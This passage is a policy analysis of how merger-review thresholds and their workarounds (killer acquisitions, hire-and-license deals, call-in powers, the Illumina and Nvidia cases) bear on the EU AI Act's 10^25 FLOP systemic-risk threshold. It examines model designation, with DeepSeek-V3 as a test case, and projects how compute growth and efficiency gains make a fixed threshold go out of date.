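A merger just below the threshold does the most damage if the buyer wants to shut the target down. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for established drug companies that bought an innovative rival solely to end its project and prevent future competition. Drug development suits this question because public records of trials and approvals let researchers see when work on a project stops.

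Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports the main result of a study that compared two groups of acquired drugs, those that overlapped with a product the buyer already had and those that did not. Two drugs overlap if they treat the same kind of disease in the same way. The overlapping drugs were 23.4% less likely to remain in development. If 50 of every 100 other acquired drugs were still in development some years later, only about 38 of every 100 overlapping ones would be.

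The effect was stronger where the buyer had more to lose, for example because it faced few competitors or its patent had many years left. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. A disproportionate share of these deals fell just below the notification threshold.

Critics have proposed innocent explanations. *Killing Innovation*, an article on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s website, lists several: a buyer with two similar drugs may sensibly continue only the better one, a whole class of drugs may turn out to have a safety problem, or the buyer may want the target's scientists for other work. Economists Incorporated also disputes the study's definition of overlap, which excludes two antidepressants that act on the brain in different ways, although a doctor might choose between them.

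The study addresses some of these explanations. Its regressions, presented in slides on *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2020), cover 143,569 observations and compare each drug with others of the same age, disease class and mechanism. A safety problem that affected the whole class would reduce development of all of them, whoever owned them. Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether buyers were choosing the better drug or moving staff and technology to other projects, and concluded that neither explained the result.

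The best reply to the critics is that the deals cluster just below the notification threshold. A buyer that abandons a drug for scientific reasons has no particular reason to have paid slightly less than the threshold for it. Defining overlap more broadly or narrowly could change the estimated number of killer acquisitions, but would not by itself cause this clustering.

The finding may not extend far beyond the drug industry. The economists Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017, and found only one possible killer acquisition. The buyers had discontinued many of the companies' products, but usually seemed to have bought the companies for their staff or technology.

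### The US rule against avoidance devices

A US regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, requires the authorities to disregard any arrangement used "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and to apply the law to the substance of the transaction. HSF Kramer calls enforcement of the rule sporadic. Its review of the main cases covers three lawsuits in 1988, one in 1992 and one in 2019, all of which were settled.

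The 1988 cases concerned investors who wanted to build up stakes in listed companies without alerting those companies. An investor bought shares up to the notification threshold, which was $15 million at the time, and had an investment bank buy more. A side agreement let the investor buy the bank's holding later and let the bank require the investor to buy it. The government argued that the bank was only the investor's agent, so the two holdings should count as one. One of the investors, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000.

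Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership for the same purpose. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. None of the three held half of the partnership, so under the notification rules nobody controlled it, and because it was new, it had no balance sheet that could meet the size test. Beazer later bought out the two institutions on terms agreed in advance. In 1992 it paid $760,000 to settle.

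Canon bought Toshiba's medical business in 2016, when Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March. That was too soon for a merger review, so Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over the rest of the business, while a specially created company bought the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon filed its notification afterwards and exercised the options once the authorities had cleared the deal. The authorities argued that Canon had owned the business in substance since March, because it bore the risk if the value fell. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty, together less than 0.1% of the price.

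Lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends. After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a test of whether the parties structured the deal to benefit from avoiding or delaying a filing. Read literally, that test could cover a buyer who sets a price of $99 million because the threshold is $100 million. Wollmann's appendix also treats manipulating the price to avoid notification as forbidden. HSF Kramer argues instead that companies may price a deal just under the threshold to avoid notification, because they have not bought anything worth more.

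HSF Kramer advises companies on such deals, but its reading fits the wording of the rule better in the simplest case. If the seller accepts $99 million and nothing else, the substance of the transaction is a $99 million purchase. If the seller also gets $5 million through an inflated salary, the substance is a $104 million purchase, and the rule should apply. The contract terms that Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found are harder to classify, because an authority would have to show that a job or an insurance policy was part of the price.

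### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

AI companies can obtain much of what a merger offers without acquiring the other company, even when they pay far more than the notification threshold. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of the AI start-up Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use its models. Inflection remained a separate company and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

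Microsoft would have had to notify the US authorities if it had bought Inflection outright for $650 million, since the threshold that year was $119.5 million. But the law covers purchases of shares and assets. HSF Kramer explains that the FTC office in charge of the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence (one that leaves the owner free to license others) does not count as an asset. Hiring any number of people does not count as buying an asset either.

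The three main authorities treated the Inflection deal differently:

- **United States:** The FTC opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid notification. No enforcement case followed in the cases that HSF Kramer reviewed in May 2026.
- **United Kingdom:** The Competition and Markets Authority began looking into the deal in April 2024, along with Microsoft's partnership with Mistral and Amazon's with Anthropic, according to Consilium Law. In September it decided that the team and the licence together amounted to a business, so the deal was a merger that it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.
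- **European Union:** The Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's turnover was below the EU thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that the Commission could not accept such requests from states that lacked the power to review the deal themselves.

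Germany's competition authority took a similar view in November 2024, saying that hiring a company's staff could count as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to review the deal.

The reasoning in the British and German decisions shows that an authority can treat such a deal as a merger despite its form if the law defines mergers broadly. The US rules define them more narrowly, and the deals have become larger. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. The companies did not file a merger notification for the deal.

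Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 to ask whether it had chosen this structure to escape review. They argued that the licence would be worth less to anyone else once Groq had lost the people who could improve the technology. The same month, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called such deals a "red flag".

HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule should not normally apply, because these deals lack the features of the earlier cases. Nobody acts as a hidden agent, no ownership changes hands after a delayed filing, and Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. The firm concedes that a licence might be exclusive in practice if the seller closed down after granting it. But under the FTC staff's test, the authorities could ask whether Nvidia would have chosen a licence if it had not wanted to avoid a filing.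 No court has decided which approach is right. The authorities could also change the notification rules, as they did in 2013 for certain pharmaceutical licences.

### From deal prices to training compute

The 2001 increase in the merger notification threshold is a warning about raising an AI threshold, because investigations of the exempted deals almost stopped even though the ban on harmful mergers had not changed. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission under the compute presumption. Unlike the merging companies, which were still bound by the ban, the developer would also no longer have to evaluate the model or report incidents, unless the Commission designated the model individually.

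The increase in mergers between rivals is a less reliable guide to what developers would do. Rivals often merge because weaker competition is profitable, whereas a developer rarely profits from making its model dangerous. A developer might still spend less on testing if nobody required the results. Outsiders would find this hard to notice in an unreleased model, just as cutbacks are harder to notice at a dialysis clinic than at a hospital.

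The evidence on bunching applies to AI training runs only very close to the threshold. A buyer can cut a stated price from $104 million to $97 million and make up the difference elsewhere. A developer that cuts a training run from 1.04 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP gives up a little capability. The model's error would rise by about 1%, based on the relationship between compute and prediction error that Pistillo and Villalobos used. Many developers might accept that to avoid the duties.

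Getting below a threshold from well above it can be harder for an AI developer than for merging companies. To get from 3 × 10^25 to below 10^25, a developer would have to use about two-thirds less compute, which would raise the error by about 18% by the same relationship, unless it used distillation or another method that the count leaves out. Microsoft paid Inflection more than five times the merger threshold and obtained its team and technology without a filing.

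Hire-and-license deals could also affect California's revenue test, which counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. If a large company licenses a small laboratory's models and hires some of its staff without taking control of it, the two are not affiliates, so the large company's revenue does not count towards the $500 million threshold for the laboratory.

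## Powers to act below the line

Legislators usually deal with under-inclusive thresholds by giving an authority a call-in power, which lets it review cases below the threshold. Such a power could cover a licensing deal that merger rules miss or an unusually capable model trained with little compute. It also reduces legal certainty for companies to some extent, because the authority may still review a company that has confirmed it falls below every threshold, perhaps after the company has signed a contract or released a model.

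### Illumina and Grail

Grail develops blood tests that detect cancer early. Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, founded Grail in 2016 and later spun it out. On 21 September 2020, the companies announced that Illumina would buy Grail back for about $8 billion. EU merger thresholds are based on turnover, and Grail had none anywhere in the world. The deal also fell below the national thresholds in Europe, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), so the companies did not have to notify any authority there. They did have to file in the United States because of the deal's value, and the FTC challenged the deal.

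The European Commission was concerned that Grail's rivals depended on Illumina's sequencing machines, which Illumina could make more expensive or withhold once it owned Grail. After receiving a complaint, the Commission turned to Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which allows member states to ask it to examine a merger. Until 2021, according to the law firm Milbank, it had accepted such requests only from states that could review the deal themselves or had no merger law. The Commission dropped that limit in new guidance in March 2021.

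The Commission invited requests about Grail. France made one, and Greece, Belgium, Norway, Iceland and the Netherlands joined it. The Commission accepted in April 2021, nearly seven months after the companies had announced the deal.

Illumina completed the purchase that August without waiting for clearance. The General Court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction in July 2022, and the Commission prohibited the merger two months later. In 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million for completing the purchase early, fined Grail a symbolic €1,000, and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Tzanaki (2024), in *Illumina’s Light on Article 22 EUMR*, notes that the Commission had never before ordered a company to unwind a completed purchase that it had no duty to notify.

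Illumina gave up Grail in June 2024. On 3 September, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal. Three days later, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the sale order and the fine, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Illumina no longer owed the €432 million fine, but it had already lost Grail. Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* calls the result "a somewhat pyrrhic victory". The FTC had also ordered a sale, so an earlier European ruling might not have saved the deal.

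### Who may fill the gap

The Court of Justice based its ruling largely on the history of Article 22. As Tzanaki explains, the EU adopted the article in 1989 for countries that had no merger law, such as the Netherlands at the time. A 1997 amendment added a second purpose, which was to let the Commission replace several national reviews with one. Neither purpose covers a country that has a merger law but chose thresholds that exclude the deal. The court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had written that "no one can give what they do not have," meaning that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review.

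The court also relied on predictability, because companies must be able to work out easily whether they need clearance, from which authority and under what procedure. Under the Commission's reading, they could no longer work this out from turnover figures. Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) reports the court's concern that companies would have had to approach each national authority informally. A buyer that wanted certainty might have had to ask more than two dozen authorities about a target with no European sales.

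The Commission's strongest argument was that merger control is less effective when turnover thresholds miss valuable companies that have not yet sold anything. The court answered that "it is for the EU legislature alone" to revise the thresholds or add a safeguard for deals below them. The Merger Regulation already contains a simplified procedure for changing its thresholds, and that procedure could also be used to add a test based on deal value. Member states can also lower their own thresholds.

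Tzanaki traces this strictness to a political bargain in 1989, when member states gave up some of their power over mergers in return for a clear limit on the Commission's share. The new reading of Article 22 would have moved that limit without their consent. Cleary Gottlieb suggests that the Commission avoided a formal amendment because member states might have used it to make other changes. The firm represented Illumina, so it is not neutral about the Commission's motives, but any authority that has to reopen a law to change a numerical threshold risks other changes to that law.

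The Commission applied its wider reading to other deals before the court rejected it. It accepted referrals of Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, which makes chips that let vehicles communicate, and of a European energy exchange's purchase of Nasdaq's power-trading business. The companies abandoned both deals, although Qualcomm bought Autotalks in 2025, after the ruling. A power that turns out to be unlawful can still stop deals, because companies often cannot wait years for a judgment.

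### National call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

The judgment still allows referrals, but only from member states that have jurisdiction under their own rules. The Commission said it would continue to accept these, as Mondaq reports. A state can give itself that jurisdiction by passing a call-in law.

Nine EU countries had call-in powers by June 2026 and another 12 were due to get them, according to Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority, quoted in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026). Gray called the powers "pro-business" because Ireland and other countries had introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland received about 100 merger notifications in 2025, and from July 2026 its new thresholds would exempt about half of such deals from notification. Apart from Italy, nearly every country with a call-in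 power had used it only once.

Those figures support combining a higher threshold with a call-in power. About 50 Irish deals a year avoid a filing, while few companies are called in. But a low number of call-ins may also mean authorities are missing harmful deals, as US authorities did after 2001.

Italy's power is narrower than the Commission's reading of Article 22 was. The Italian authority must identify concrete risks to competition, and the deal must have closed no more than six months earlier. The companies must either meet one of Italy's two turnover thresholds or have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion. Nvidia easily meets the worldwide figure, so the authority can call in almost any Nvidia purchase if it sees a concrete risk.

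In 2024, Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Italy then referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October. According to EU Reporter, Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November. The Commission cleared it without conditions in December, about seven weeks after accepting the referral.

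Nvidia sued anyway. It argues in its application, summarised on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, that Italy's powers are "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" and that a referral based on them breaches the Illumina judgment. *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* (Boyce, 2026) reports that at the March 2026 hearing, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without legislation. *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that Norway and eight EU countries, including Italy, France and Spain, had permission to support the Commission.

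The outcome of the Illumina case favours the Commission, because Italy, unlike France, had jurisdiction under its own law. The court's reasoning that companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs clearance is more useful to Nvidia, because this is hard to tell when the power depends on an official's view of the risk. But that is mainly an objection to Italian law, and the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before an Italian court (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*).

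The General Court had not ruled by mid-June, and no judgment has become public since. If Nvidia won, the "huge headache" Gray described would follow. National authorities could still call in the deal but could not refer it to the Commission, so several might review it at different times, leaving companies with less certainty than they have now.

### Challenging a merger after it closes

The Court of Justice also told the Commission that it did not need a wider Article 22, because under the Court's Towercast judgment of March 2023, authorities and national courts can already act against some mergers below the thresholds.

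That case began in 2016, when TDF, the main operator of France's television transmission network, bought a smaller competitor called Itas. The deal was below both the French and the EU thresholds. Towercast, another competitor, complained that the purchase was an abuse of TDF's dominant position. The French authority rejected the complaint, reasoning that merger law had replaced the older rules on abuse for such deals. The Court of Justice disagreed and held that an authority can apply Article 102, the EU's ban on abuse of dominance, to a merger that no authority reviewed in advance.

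The conditions are demanding. The buyer must already be dominant, and the purchase must strengthen its position so much that the only competitors left depend on its behaviour. A large company entering a new market would rarely meet the first condition. To use this route against Microsoft's deal with Inflection, for example, an authority would have had to prove that Microsoft was dominant in a relevant market.

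Within days of the judgment, Belgium's competition authority used it to investigate Proximus, the country's largest telecoms company, for buying EDPnet, an internet provider. Proximus then sold EDPnet, and the authority closed the case. This legal route can therefore work quickly in an obvious case.

Challenging a merger as an abuse of dominance is less predictable for companies than a call-in law. No short deadline applies, so the buyer may have combined the two businesses long before an authority or competitor acts. The court preferred clear thresholds in Illumina partly because such challenges were possible, but they leave a dominant buyer with little of the certainty the thresholds were meant to provide.

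### Thresholds based on a deal's price

Germany and Austria tried to close the gap by adding another threshold, based on the price of the deal. Since 2017, Germany has required notification of some deals worth more than €400 million, and Austria of some worth more than €200 million, even if the target has little turnover. The German legislature had in mind Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which did not need clearance in Germany because WhatsApp earned so little there.

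A test based on price alone would require companies to notify deals with no connection to the country. Both laws therefore also require the target to have significant activity there. That requirement is a standard, so lawyers can disagree about whether features of a business, such as its users or research sites, are significant.

Meta's purchase of Kustomer, a maker of customer-service software, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a deal meets a threshold. Meta notified the deal in Austria, which referred it to the European Commission. The Commission cleared it in January 2022, after Meta promised competitors continued access to its messaging channels. Meta had not notified the deal in Germany, so the competition authority there had to open proceedings to establish that it was notifiable. The authority cleared the deal in February 2022, but a Düsseldorf court later held that Kustomer's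 activity in Germany was too small for the price threshold to apply.

The test has also missed the deals for which the Commission most wanted jurisdiction:

| Deal | Approximate price | Reviewable in Germany or Austria? |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina and Grail | $8 billion | No |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | $700 million | No |
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Not in Germany |

All three prices were well above €400 million. Germany could not review the Inflection deal because the company had too little activity there, and a lack of local activity probably explains the other two results. A start-up highly valued for its future products may have no European users when it is sold. Deal-value thresholds are clearly better than turnover thresholds at finding valuable young companies that already operate in a country, but they do not replace a call-in power for companies that do not operate there.

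### Gatekeepers below the user threshold

Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act expressly allows the Commission to designate a company below the Act's numerical thresholds as a gatekeeper if it meets the three underlying conditions. The Commission must consider factors including the company's size, network effects, advantages from data, and how hard it is for users to leave. The Commission bears the burden of proof in these cases, whereas a company above the thresholds has to rebut a presumption that it meets the conditions.

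The Commission first used this power on iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. It opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated the system in April 2024. iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission found that the number of end users was likely to grow, that Apple's family of products discouraged people from switching, and that developers, especially of games, could not reasonably ignore the tablet. The case shows how a further review can correct the result when a service narrowly misses one threshold but almost all the other evidence supports designation.

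Cloud computing is a harder case because the user threshold fits it badly. For cloud services, the Act counts only end users who pay the provider in some form. Someone who watches a film on a streaming service hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS) pays the streaming company, so AWS can be essential to many consumers who are not counted as its users.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to designate AWS and Microsoft Azure, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Seven months later, it took the preliminary view that both are important gateways despite missing the thresholds. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes them as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU.

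Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission had a draft decision and planned to designate both in November 2026. No final decision had become public by early December, a little over a year after the investigations began. The Act sets the Commission a 12-month target but no consequence for missing it.

### Designating an AI model below 10^25

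The AI Act's equivalent, Article 51(1)(b), lets the Commission place a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The legislature wrote this power into the Act, so the Commission does not face the problem it had in Illumina. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 51 unchanged.

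The Illumina reasoning still suggests a limit on designation. If the Commission announced that it would designate every model above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider could argue that the Commission had lowered the compute threshold without following the procedure for amending it. Designation has to rest on an assessment of the particular model.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that assessment: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach. The 10,000 figure also appears in the Digital Markets Act.

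The Annex neither weights its criteria nor sets a minimum number that a model must meet. It is also unclear whether reach alone could qualify a model. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or" impact, which suggests that a model with modest capabilities but an enormous number of users could qualify. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of such a model could argue that popularity does not create systemic risk.

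The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the tier or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

Alerts matter because the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but it first needs some reason to look at that provider. Anyone can download and test an open model, and experts can buy access to most commercial ones. A capable model that its developer uses only internally is much harder to find.

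No official source records a designation under Article 51(1)(b) so far. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) anticipated part of the difficulty by discussing qualitative criteria alongside the Commission's shortage of resources. Each designation takes staff who could otherwise supervise models already in the tier.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, before the tier's duties applied. The model is a useful test of the power because it was close to the frontier in ability but well below the compute threshold.

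The hardware method gives a rough check on the 6PD formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100:

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24

Even running without pause at that speed, the chips would have stayed just under 10^25. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' peak speed, so they could have exceeded the threshold only by running at more than half of their 8-bit maximum. The formula's estimate corresponds to only about 17% of that maximum. If the reported hours are correct, the model was almost certainly below the threshold.

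The Annex XIII criteria give a mixed answer for the model at its release:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | Yes, on the total |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Training compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Text only | No |
| Benchmarks | Ahead of GPT-4o, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probably |
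| Reach among businesses | No reliable count | Unclear |
| Registered end users | Popular chatbot, but no EU figure at release | Unclear |

Benchmarks should carry the most weight, since the question is whether the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA-diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also beat GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' combined score. V3 therefore met the test if GPT-4o counted as one of the most advanced models, but the Commission would have had a much weaker case if only the very best models counted.

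The criteria on reach work poorly for an open model like DeepSeek's V3. Businesses can download V3 and run it on their own computers without registering with DeepSeek, so the company may not know whether it has passed 10,000 business users. The official count for such a model could be low even if many businesses used it.

On balance, the Commission could have defended designating V3 in early 2025 if the power had been available. It would also have had a practical reason to act, because the designation would probably have covered R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. The Commission treats a provider's later training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

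The case for designating V3 is much weaker in December 2026, because the model is two years old and many others have overtaken it. Designation would oblige DeepSeek to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but people who had downloaded V3 would keep their copies. For an open model, the power is therefore most useful before release, when outsiders have the least evidence on which to base an alert.

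### Deadlines, criteria and hearings

| Power | What the authority must show | Time limit | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger referral (Article 22) | An effect on trade between states and a threat of significant harm to competition | States must ask within 15 working days of notification or of learning about the deal | Companies may not close once the Commission tells them of the request |
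| Italy's call-in power | Concrete risks to competition | Six months after closing | When the authority requires a notification |
| Abuse of dominance (Towercast) | A dominant buyer and a serious loss of competition | No short limit | Always |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 3(8) | The three gatekeeper conditions | A target of 12 months | Six months after designation |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the frontier | None | On designation |

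A time limit protects companies only if it starts on a date they can identify. In Illumina's case, the Commission counted the 15 working days from its own letter to the member states, not from the public announcement months earlier. Italy's limit is more useful to a buyer because it starts when the deal closes.

The AI Act does not limit how long after a model's release the Commission can designate it, and Article 90, as adopted in 2024, sets no deadline for answering an alert. The 2026 amendments show that the legislature can set such a deadline. They give the AI Office four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach involving certain AI systems.

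The Act does better on criteria, since Annex XIII is public and more specific than "concrete risks to competition". Its article on designation does not spell out a hearing, but Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules, including at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company also receives preliminary findings, so it can respond to the Commission's reasoning, as Amazon and Microsoft could from June. A designated AI provider can seek reassessment later.

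An AI provider also risks less than a merging company, because the systemic-risk duties do not apply to the period before designation. Illumina became subject to a ban on closing its $8 billion purchase while the deal was under way, and was then fined for breaking it. DeepSeek would have had new duties from the date of the decision but no penalty for having released V3 without meeting them. More of the harm from delay falls on the public, because if the Commission designates a model a year after release, the provider has had no duty under the tier to assess or mitigate the model's risks during that year.

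## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same while training runs grow, so more models cross it and a smaller share of them are at the frontier. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models with that capability begin to appear below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold therefore becomes more important each year.

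### Frontier growth and efficiency in symbols

Suppose the largest training run uses F operations today and grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a fixed threshold T is this fraction of the largest run:

T ÷ (F × g^t)

Suppose also that a certain capability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this amount by e each year. After t years, it takes:

C ÷ e^t

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. The efficiency factor, e, is far less certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

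EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra the same month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. The table starts from that model and applies both rates for three years.

| Measure | December 2023 | December 2026, central estimate | December 2026, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 |
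| 10^25 as a share of the largest run | 1/5 | 1/625 | 1/320 to 1/1,080 |
| Compute needed to match a 10^25 model of 2023 | 10^25 | 10^22 | 1.25 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^19 |

If these rates held, a model could now cross the threshold with less than 1% of the compute of the largest run. A developer could also match a 2023 model that was right at the threshold with a thousandth of its compute, which one A100 chip could supply in about a year at its rated speed. That amount is below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for calling a model general-purpose at all.

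### Is the frontier still growing fivefold?

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came 19 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra and used ten times as much compute, while fivefold annual growth would have produced a factor of 13. Measured against Grok 4, the threshold is one-fiftieth of the frontier. The true fraction could be much smaller, since companies rarely publish their compute, but the table's 1/625 is a projection that nobody outside the companies can confirm.

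Growth in training compute has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on additional training for a smaller model. Ho observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Growth could slow further if training runs stop getting longer. Developers have increased compute partly by training for longer, and the length of leading runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because beyond that point it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods. The annual growth factor g would then fall from 5 to about 3.6, and three years of growth would multiply the frontier by about 46 instead of 125.

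The other limit is the supply of chips. The leading laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI points out that this share cannot grow forever. Once it stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If g fell to that rate, the frontier would grow 16-fold in three years.

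Company spending shows little sign of this limit yet. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance every year, which suggests their compute is growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively. These figures include the compute that customers use, so they are only a rough check on growth in training compute, but they are close to Epoch AI's range for g.

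### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Researchers can estimate e by picking a level of capability and tracking the least compute needed to reach it over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models with similar scores and selects those that used less compute than any earlier model in their group. If a group has at least three such models, it fits a line to them, and the slope gives the yearly fall in compute. The paper's central estimate by this method is 10-fold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. Its main statistical model gives 6-fold.

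Trend lines fitted to so few data points can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The difference in compute more likely reflects differences between the two companies than a month of progress.

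*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a higher estimate. It measures how quickly later developers can match a capability already reached by someone else. The compute they need falls 16-fold a year at the median across capability levels, and 60-fold in an average weighted by judgment. The 60-fold rate would halve the necessary compute every two months. Later developers have an advantage because they can train on the stronger model's output or imitate the model directly.

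Some researchers try to exclude shortcuts such as distillation from their estimates to isolate the effect of better algorithms. For a legal threshold, the estimate should include them, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train a parent model. A company that distils a dangerous ability into a small model brings that ability below the threshold, even without inventing anything new.

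*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a fixed threshold to go out of date more slowly. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because improvements of this kind help most in large training runs, part of what looks like steady invention may come from applying a few old inventions at growing scale. In that case, slower growth in the largest training runs would also slow efficiency gains.

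By that study's figures, progress at 10^23 FLOP is about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, matching a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP today, 90 times the central estimate in the table. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this result extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. It also relies on other research for the effect of better training data, and Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the progress.

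Ho finds his best guess, that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that the later model used compute about a million times more efficiently. The two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain.

A fixed threshold is vulnerable even if training efficiency improves at the slow end of the range. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and efficiency doubles each year, the compute needed for it falls below 10^25 FLOP in about 19 months. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, this takes less than six months. DeepSeek-V3, released seven months after GPT-4o, beat it with less than a tenth of that model's estimated compute.

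As small models improve, a fixed compute threshold can also miss capable ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. A model with 30 billion parameters can fit on such a card once compressed. By the 6PD formula, it would stay below 10^25 FLOP even if trained on 50 trillion tokens.

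### How many models cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 exceeding 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). When they wrote in April 2025, the totals were about 30 and 2.

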